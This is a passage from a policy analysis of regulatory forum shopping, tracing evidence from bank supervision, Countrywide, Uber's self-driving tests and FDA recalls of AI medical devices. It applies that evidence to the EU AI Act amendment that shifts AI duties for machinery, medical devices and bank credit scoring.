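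Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) had a better test in *Supervising Failing Banks*. As the 2008 financial crisis began, some banks on the rotation happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. The two groups had been almost identical at the end of 2007, each with an average rating of 1.58. Supervisors then became so busy that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a bank's first examiner affected how closely it was watched for years afterward.

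Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%. This increase is not necessarily a sign of harm, because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes, and the stricter ones closed failing banks about a year sooner. The deposit insurance fund also lost about 9 cents less per dollar of a failed bank's assets, compared with an average loss of about 23 cents. These two estimates rest on only 116 failed banks. Stricter supervision also reduced loan growth by an estimated 5.8 percentage points between 2008 and 2013, according to work Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) presented at a conference.

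Both sides of the argument about overlap can cite these studies. Federal examiners often caught problems that state examiners had rated more leniently, which suggests that overlapping regulators can reinforce each other. But state examiners then reversed some of the correction, which would not have happened if the bank had faced the stricter supervisor every time.

An earlier change in the rules helps separate the two effects. Before the rotation, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks before and after the supervisors began to alternate, using similar national banks and savings institutions as a control group. Alternation reduced banks' expenses, but ratings became more generous and banks reported fewer bad loans. Joint supervision was therefore stricter than alternation. The researchers assume that the tougher supervisor's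 view prevailed in joint oversight, so a federal supervisor working alone every year might have been just as strict.

The reasons for state leniency matter for other fields. State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high, probably because they did not want to close a local employer or cut off credit. They were also more lenient in states that spent a smaller share of their budget on training examiners. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them later moved into finance, perhaps because those states hired better people.

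### Banks that switched

Banks did not choose their examiners under the rotation, so those results show only that regulators differ. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) studied banks that chose their regulator by switching between national and state charters. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got a better rating at their next examination, compared with roughly two thirds of those that switched. For state banks, the figures were a third of those that stayed and half of those that switched.

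Banks that switch may get better ratings because they are healthier, since a new regulator is supposed to turn away banks in serious trouble. To account for this, Rezende looked at switches that banks made to save on fees. The OCC and most states charge the banks they supervise, and the difference can be large for a small bank. Rezende calculated what each regulator would charge if banks differed only in size, then used the result to isolate switching that was unrelated to a bank's health. Switching still improved ratings, and raised the chance of a 1 or 2 to almost 100%. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, so their ratings were probably too generous.

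The improvement occurred whichever way banks switched. Rezende's results are consistent with fee-dependent regulators competing for banks by treating newcomers well. If banks were simply leaving a strict regulator for a lenient one, those moving the other way should have done worse. The study covers banks with at most $500 million in assets, for which fees matter most.

Some switches caused trouble even though no one intended to be lenient. Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006 and kept a good rating, partly because the OCC did not know what the previous regulators had been doing about its problems. Silverton Bank moved in 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had already noticed significant weaknesses. The OCC did its first full examination of Silverton 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, five months past the limit, and gave the bank a rating of 5. Both banks failed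 in 2009. Colonial Bank, which left the OCC in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, also failed in 2009.

The best-known switch was by Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender. In November 2006, American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that Countrywide planned to move $88.9 billion of assets from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which some people considered more tolerant. Countrywide's stated reason, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, was that it wanted a single primary regulator. The official inquiry into the crisis, as Agarwal and colleagues cite it, found that the OCC had been looking harder at Countrywide's property appraisals and that the Federal Reserve disliked its "option ARM" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little that their debt grew.

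Countrywide may have wanted both less paperwork and less scrutiny. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the wider pattern "a race to the weakest supervisor". But it also concluded that regulators had ample powers and chose not to use them, and Countrywide had made many of its risky loans before it switched regulators. The switch is therefore good evidence of forum shopping, but much weaker evidence that forum shopping caused the losses.

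Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and made it harder for banks to switch regulators. *The Death of a Regulator*, by João Granja and Christian Leuz, found that former OTS banks then faced stricter supervision and increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. The increase was largest at banks that had plenty of capital or had changed how they were managed. Correia and colleagues instead found a fall in credit. The results may differ because strictness has different effects in a crisis and in a recovery.

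Some companies prefer a strict regulator. The University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* (2019) describes research in which many new banks chose the strictest of three federal regulators, regardless of how well they managed risk. Their boards seem to have wanted the reputation that came with it. A strict regulator can therefore attract careless companies as well as careful ones, and customers may trust both equally.

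### When nobody has to move

A regulator may become more lenient just because a rival exists, even if no one leaves for the rival. The economist Diego Hernandez tested a version of this with the World Bank, which attaches policy conditions to its loans. His paper *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) compared loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013, and found that the World Bank set fewer conditions for countries that also received Chinese aid. The commonly quoted estimate is 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in that aid, so a one-point increase would reduce 20 conditions to 17.

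The comparison is limited because China did not choose its borrowers at random, and the World Bank might have relaxed its terms for some of them anyway. Counting conditions also gives trivial and demanding ones equal weight, and does not measure whether people in the borrowing country ended up worse off. Borrowers also need the lender's money, whereas companies usually want to avoid their regulators altogether.

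If AI regulators behave like this, counting the companies that moved will understate the problem. The effect will also be hard to detect. For example, worries about competitiveness may have contributed to the EU's delay of its high-risk duties, but late technical standards were also a reason.

### What AI companies have done

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but it gives no example of one that has. Companies have responded to AI rules in several other ways that people often call forum shopping, although the effects on safety are quite different.

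| Response | Example | Effect on the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a market | An employer avoided using hiring software for New York jobs | Nothing left to regulate there |
| Delaying a product | Meta held back its AI assistant in the EU | Still applies at launch |
| Suing or lobbying | xAI challenged Colorado's AI law | Disappears for everyone if the company wins |
| Declining a voluntary code | Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice | The law behind the code still applies |
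| Switching authority | OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users' data | Same law, different lead enforcer |

The EU Code is the most common example. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright. Both companies are still subject to the Act and to oversight by the AI Office. Meta may have gained some freedom in how it complies, at the risk of closer questioning. xAI's choice is a poor example of avoiding safety rules because it accepted the safety chapter.

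Delays are also hard to interpret. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the Irish data protection authority asked it to stop plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Europeans got a limited version in March 2025, later than Americans got the assistant. Whether Europeans were safer in the meantime depends on what Meta changed. A company can also use a delay to put pressure on legislators.

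OpenAI's change of supervisor more closely resembles the banking cases. While OpenAI had no European base, any national data protection authority could act against it directly. Italy's did in 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable there for about a month. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Dublin subsidiary responsible for European users' data. Under the GDPR, the Irish authority then took the lead in most new cross-border cases. Critics have long accused that authority of being slow with technology companies, but it has also issued some of the largest GDPR fines and intervened over Meta's assistant. Dublin also attracts companies with its skilled staff and low corporate tax. Like Countrywide, OpenAI gained a single main supervisor, but there is no public evidence that it was looking for a weak one.

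The clearest case of an AI company moving to avoid a requirement is Uber's transfer of its self-driving cars from California to Arizona. In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in the cars in San Francisco without the test permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations within days, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor welcomed the company. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the main cause was the car's human operator, who had been looking at a phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

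California's permit might not have prevented the death. It mostly required insurance, trained operators and reports to the state, and Uber got one in March 2017 without much difficulty. Still, Uber could move easily because it was testing, and Arizona's roads were as useful for that as California's. Frontier developers are in a similar position when they train and test models internally, since they can do this far from their customers.

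Companies can also look for a lenient certifier. A medical-device maker can apply to a certifier, called a notified body, in any EU country, and the certificate is valid across the EU. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the faults of a recalled model and found a notified body prepared to approve it. The EU has since tightened its rules on these bodies. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so there is no record yet of how AI vendors will choose certifiers. But vendors pay their certifiers, so the incentives resemble those in Rezende's study.

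### The pull of a strict market

A large market can also pull companies toward stricter rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car-emission standards, which manufacturers and other states followed because Californians bought so many cars. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two.

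Bradford sets out five conditions. The market must be large, its rules strict, and its regulators able to enforce them. The rules must cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than investors' money. It must also be impractical for the company to run separate versions for different places.

The last condition is the least certain for AI. Suppose the triage tool's vendor would lose $1 million a year in American sales by giving American hospitals the more cautious European version. If a separate American version costs $3 million a year to build and test, the vendor will sell the cautious one everywhere. If making the American version only requires changing a setting, at a cost of $50,000, American patients will get the less cautious one.

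Companies have responded to the same law in opposite ways. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers worldwide. Facebook moved the contracts of some 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which left them outside the law. X's geoblock on Grok likewise applied only in some countries.

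How a developer fixes a problem therefore affects who benefits. If it removes dangerous material from a model's training data, every customer of that model gets the safer version, because training a second model for countries with weaker rules would be very expensive. A filter on the model's answers, however, is easy to switch off by country. Testing falls between the two. A developer that finds a fault while testing for a European regulator can use that knowledge to fix the model in other countries, but it doesn't have to.

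*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in this way, particularly through large American companies that sell high-risk systems. The prediction was based on a draft of the law and is still untested.

Whether companies move to a weaker regulator or comply with a stricter one depends largely on whether they can switch without losing customers. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, could still lend to borrowers in Ohio after it changed supervisors. An AI developer can't avoid the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters from Paris to Dublin or San Francisco, because the Act applies to models sold in the EU and the AI Office supervises them wherever the developer is based. The European market gives developers less reason to comply if they have few customers there, are testing models internally, or release models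 that anyone can download from a country that doesn't enforce such rules.

Where companies can still choose their certifier or authority, the banking cases suggest some precautions. Rules could require a new certifier or authority to obtain the previous one's files before accepting a company, which might have exposed Vineyard's problems. The old authority could finish any case it had already opened, so that a company like Colonial could not leave just before a downgrade. Paying certifiers from a common fund and assigning them to vendors by rotation would remove much of their reason to be lenient with new customers.

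## Does removing an overlapping rule lower protection?

A company has less reason to look for a lenient authority if legislators remove one of the overlapping rules it faces. The EU has started to reduce overlap between the AI Act and other laws. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment of July 2026, removes AI in machinery from the Act's direct high-risk duties and directs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Medical devices stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit particular duties if device law protects people at least as well. As under the original Act, banks can meet some duties through governance rules that their supervisors already enforce.

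The high-risk duties have not started, so there are no accident figures from before and after the change. But the adopted text makes it possible to work out which protections might lapse and for how long. American records of faulty medical devices also give some indication of the hazards that a sector's own law misses.

| | Machinery | Medical devices | Banks' credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | Machinery law, once the Commission adds them | AI Act, minus any duties the Commission limits | AI Act, partly met through banking rules |
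| Commission's deadline | New requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | Must specify the limits by 2 August 2027 | None |
| AI duties start | By 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules until then | Machinery law | Device law | Banking and data-protection law |
| If the Commission is late | No AI Act duties take over | The AI Act's duties apply in full | No effect |

### Machinery

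Machinery is now in Section B of Annex I, so the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block.

Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act on machinery and can extend that by two more, so the Commission has to finish by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting that August's deadline. Manufacturers will want the text much sooner. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that build AI, and most of the companies thought it typically takes 12 months to comply with a single technical standard.

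The move to Section B did not cause the delay that trade unions object to. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a "two-year limbo" for workers' safeguards. But the amendment postponed the high-risk duties for every product in Annex I to August 2028, so machine makers would have had no such duties before then even without the move.

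The move matters more after that date. If the Commission does nothing, makers of medical devices will have to meet all the AI Act's duties, but no AI Act duties will return to fill the gap for machinery. Recitals in the European Union's amendment say the deadline is meant to avoid a legal gap, but the amendment sets no consequence for missing it. A delay is quite possible, since late technical standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Legislators could have removed the risk by keeping machinery under the AI Act until the replacement applied.

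Machines will still be regulated in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and already contains some rules on AI. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Control systems of this kind must also record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Many models stop learning before the machine goes on sale, and it is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers them.

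The replacement may also be narrower than the original. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but this list omits the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Under the AI Act, an employer would have had to put competent people in charge of oversight and tell workers about the system before using it. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to provide safe equipment and training, but the Machinery Regulation is poorly suited to recreating the AI Act's duties for employers because it mainly binds companies that make and sell machines.

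The list also omits the written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model. A machine maker that builds on another company's model may therefore have to negotiate for test access without a law to support its request.

### The forklift and the "safety component"

Ståhl and Romani illustrate their concern with an imaginary warehouse forklift whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the AI doesn't recognise them as a person, and the driver has to stop the forklift. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record.

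The example shows the purpose of the AI Act's requirements. Checks on training data might have revealed that the data included too few people partly hidden by boxes, and logs would have helped investigators. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty might have supplied the missing log, so Ståhl and Romani go too far when they write that the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But they are right about training data, where the Regulation requires much less.

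They are also right that technical standards can't fill the gap. Machines that follow the AI Act's standards get a presumption of conformity, but until the Commission writes the AI requirements for machinery, there is nothing for them to be presumed to conform to. Until then, a manufacturer that ignores the standards breaks no AI-specific duty.

They also worry that legislators will further narrow the term "safety component", which helps decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Industry had complained that the term was too broad. Transport companies told Kilian and colleagues that nearly all their dynamic systems would count as high-risk, even for routine functions such as route planning.

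The amendment now defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes AI used solely for convenience, automation, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety, but still includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's emergency brake clearly qualifies. A route planner for the same forklift is a harder case, because customers buy it to save time but a bad route could send the forklift down a walkway. If that would endanger people, the planner is a safety component too.

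The new definition therefore excludes less than it first appears to. In practice, though, the provider states the system's purpose and makes the initial classification. If it wrongly decides that its planner is only an efficiency tool, an authority may not examine the planner until someone gets hurt.

### What machine makers save

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release about the political agreement in May, estimated that moving machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. It based the figure on the study by Kilian and colleagues but did not explain the calculation.

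The study's section on costs does not contain the €600,000 figure. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000–300,000, and one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. The staff costs, the certification and the legal technology companies' highest figure add up to €600,000, but this may be a coincidence, and the sum would combine costs from different companies.

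These amounts were also mostly forecasts of what the whole AI Act would cost, from interviews held before the standards were ready. A machine manufacturer will save only the duplicated part of that cost, because similar requirements are due to return through machinery law. It also would not have needed two separate assessments, because products in Section A have a combined one.

Some saving is still likely, particularly for a small company that would otherwise have to follow two laws with different definitions. Machine makers' records of the work they did twice would give a better estimate. Kilian and colleagues didn't set out to measure duplicated work, and they have their own ties to industry. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

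### Medical devices

Medical-device makers get relief only if the Commission uses its power under the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act. It can do so only where device law protects people at least as well as the AI Act duty in question. This test is stricter than the one for machinery, where the new requirements need only provide protection "consistent with" the AI Act.

The Commission can limit most of the duties on makers and suppliers, including those on risk management, data, logs, accuracy and quality systems. It cannot use Article 2(13) to remove the duties of a hospital that uses the device, or the maker's duties to monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. The hospital therefore keeps the kind of user duties that no longer apply to machinery.

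For the triage tool, the Commission might decide that the quality system required by device law is enough. It would have more trouble dropping the AI Act's rules on training data, because device law deals less with whether the data represent all the patients the tool will assess. The amendment is meant partly to reduce duplication, but its recitals give the Commission a reason to be cautious. They describe bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and present the Act as adding to product laws without duplicating them.

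The Commission welcomed the agreement but was "deeply concerned" about having to specify the limits by 2 August 2027, according to its statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It had wanted to deal with overlaps as they arose, including those from future product laws, and feared that the deadline would turn the mechanism into "a one-time exercise".

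The adopted text partly answers this concern. The Commission has the power for five years from 27 July 2026, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Later acts therefore look possible, although an opponent could argue that the Commission had missed its only deadline. A more serious difficulty is that the Commission has to compare the two laws a year before the AI Act's duties apply to any device, so it will have to judge from their wording, without experience of which duties prevent harm.

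The deadline also leaves device makers little time. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can add three more, so an act adopted on 2 August 2027 might not enter into force until February 2028. Makers would then have six months before their duties start, but companies told Kilian and colleagues that they needed twice that long for one standard. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the AI Act together with product laws, and it warned that this deadline might make the guidelines less reliable.

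Until August 2028, only device law applies, so patients are covered by its clinical and safety requirements but not by the AI Act's additional ones. For some products this will last much longer, because the exemption for systems already on the market also covers new units of the same model. A private hospital could buy a new AI scanner in 2032 that no one has assessed under the AI Act. Public hospitals have more protection because systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030.

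A pending Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise device law would move medical devices to Section B as well. The Commission says the July amendment doesn't affect that proposal. DIGITALEUROPE wants the change and complains that legislators left medical technology behind. If legislators agree to it, patients will face the same risk as warehouse workers unless the AI Act's duties stay in force until replacements apply. Hospitals could also lose AI-specific duties that Article 2(13) would have preserved.

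### Banks

The arrangement for banks leaves less room for a gap because it does not depend on a future Commission decision. It also covers only part of one duty, running a quality management system. From December 2027, a bank must still have a system for managing the AI's risks, monitor the AI in use and report serious incidents. The Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy also still apply.

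In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. The EBA planned to spend 2026 and 2027 promoting cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* adds that the EBA called the AI Act complementary to banking law but cautioned that companies would have to work to combine the two.

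This is good evidence that a bank can obey both laws, but weaker evidence that banking law would be enough without the AI Act, because two laws can be compatible and still protect different people. Suppose 2,000 of a bank's 100,000 loan applicants belong to a small immigrant community, and its model wrongly rejects 10% of them. The bank loses 200 good customers, or 0.2% of all applicants. That hardly affects its finances, so a supervisor worried about solvency might never notice. The AI Act's requirement to look for bias in the data gives the bank a specific reason to check.

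Banks may also fall short of the rules in practice. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Central Bank found only a few companies effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models. If banks don't yet apply their existing rules properly to AI, substituting those rules for AI Act duties could protect applicants less than the EBA's comparison suggests.

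The arrangement is for "financial institutions", a term the AI Act does not define, so there is some doubt about who qualifies. During the negotiations Ireland asked for a definition based on a list of laws, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The adopted amendment defines small and medium-sized companies but not financial institutions. A technology company that sells scoring software to banks is probably not a financial institution, so it would need its own quality system even if its customers did not.

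### What device recalls show

To judge whether a sector's own law is enough, researchers need to know what goes wrong with AI products covered only by that law. The best records are for medical devices in the United States, where the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Findings from these devices may not apply in Europe. Most of them reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but generally doesn't require testing on new patients.

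*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with recall records up to November 2024. There were 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

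Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units, which gives customers more chances to find a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a weaker link between validation and recalls. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, and manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by then.

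| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. In their model, a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Both teams used much the same FDA list, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

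Recalls are also an incomplete measure, because a device can work as designed and still fail to help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or serious illness. Because the researchers found the trials through links in FDA documents, they may have missed some. Even so, many of the clinical studies that Ren and colleagues counted probably measured only how accurately a device read an image or predicted a diagnosis.

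Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool that more than half of American hospitals had installed. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Researchers can find failures like this by comparing a tool's advice with what happened to patients, but they could easily miss them if they count recalls instead.

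### What a second rule might have caught

None of the three studies compared devices with and without an AI-specific law, so any answer is an inference from the devices' faults. The table uses recall causes from Lee and colleagues and problem reports collected by Ren and colleagues. The last column compares them with the AI Act's requirements.

| Problem | How common | What the AI Act's requirements might add |
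|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 of 182 recalls | Checks on training data and accuracy, if the AI caused the error |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 of 182 recalls | Robustness tests, though ordinary software testing may find the same faults |
| Physical or biochemical hazard | 27 of 182 recalls | Very little |
| Use that the maker did not expect | Reported for 12 of 43 recalled devices | Clearer instructions, and duties on the hospital |

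The largest group looks promising for an AI-specific rule, but 109 is an upper limit because an AI-enabled device may also contain sensors, pumps or chemicals, any of which can cause a wrong measurement. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. This suggests that many recalls had little to do with AI.

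The AI Act would not necessarily have produced the missing clinical studies either. It requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but it does not require trials of whether patients live longer or recover sooner. European device law already requires clinical evidence, so the American gap looks more like a weakness in device law than the lack of a separate AI law. Stricter clinical requirements from the FDA would probably prevent more of these failures than adding an AI law would.

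The AI Act adds more on how people use devices, because device law mainly binds the manufacturer, while the Act also gives the hospital duties. In Ren and colleagues' model, devices with reported usage problems had roughly three times the risk of recall, although the estimate was imprecise and only just consistent with no effect. If this link is real, the user duties that the EU dropped for machinery may be among the more useful ones.

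Requirements to examine performance in different groups could also help. Only nine of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found reported results for any subgroup; three reported results by race or ethnicity, and none by language. A triage tool could do well on average and still misjudge patients who describe their symptoms in a second language, and neither a recall database nor a trial without subgroup results would reveal that.

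More monitoring after sale might catch some of the remaining problems. Ren and colleagues searched American problem reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no match for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The warning signs may never have reached a public database, or the search may not have linked them to the right product.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The obvious test would compare recalls of European devices before and after August 2028, but it would need many devices. Suppose manufacturers recall 5% of AI devices under device law alone. Researchers would need about 900 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall to 4%, they would need about 6,700 in each group. The two groups together would be roughly ten times the number of AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end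 of 2025. A smaller study that found no difference might therefore rule out a large effect of the AI Act, but not a modest one.

Changes in behaviour could also distort such a comparison. Makers may rush products to market before August 2028 to avoid the new duties, which would make the earlier group worse than usual. The AI Act's monitoring duties could uncover more faults, so recalls might rise even as patients became safer.

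Notified bodies could produce useful evidence much sooner. They will assess devices against both the AI Act and device law, so they could record every fault they make a manufacturer correct and which law required the correction. If almost every fault also violated device law, the Commission would have a good reason to limit more AI Act duties. If many serious faults violated only the AI Act's rules on data or human oversight, moving devices to Section B would look dangerous. The first records would probably arrive too late for the Commission's August 2027 deadline, which is a practical reason to let it revise the limits later.

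The amendment lets EU countries permit supervised tests of AI in machinery under real conditions, to check whether it meets requirements like those in the AI Act. A country could use these tests to count how often a forklift fails to recognise a partly hidden person, without waiting for an accident. Bank supervisors could run a simpler test. They could send a scoring model pairs of applications that differ only in details linked to ethnicity, then check whether the bank's existing controls had already found any difference in the scores.
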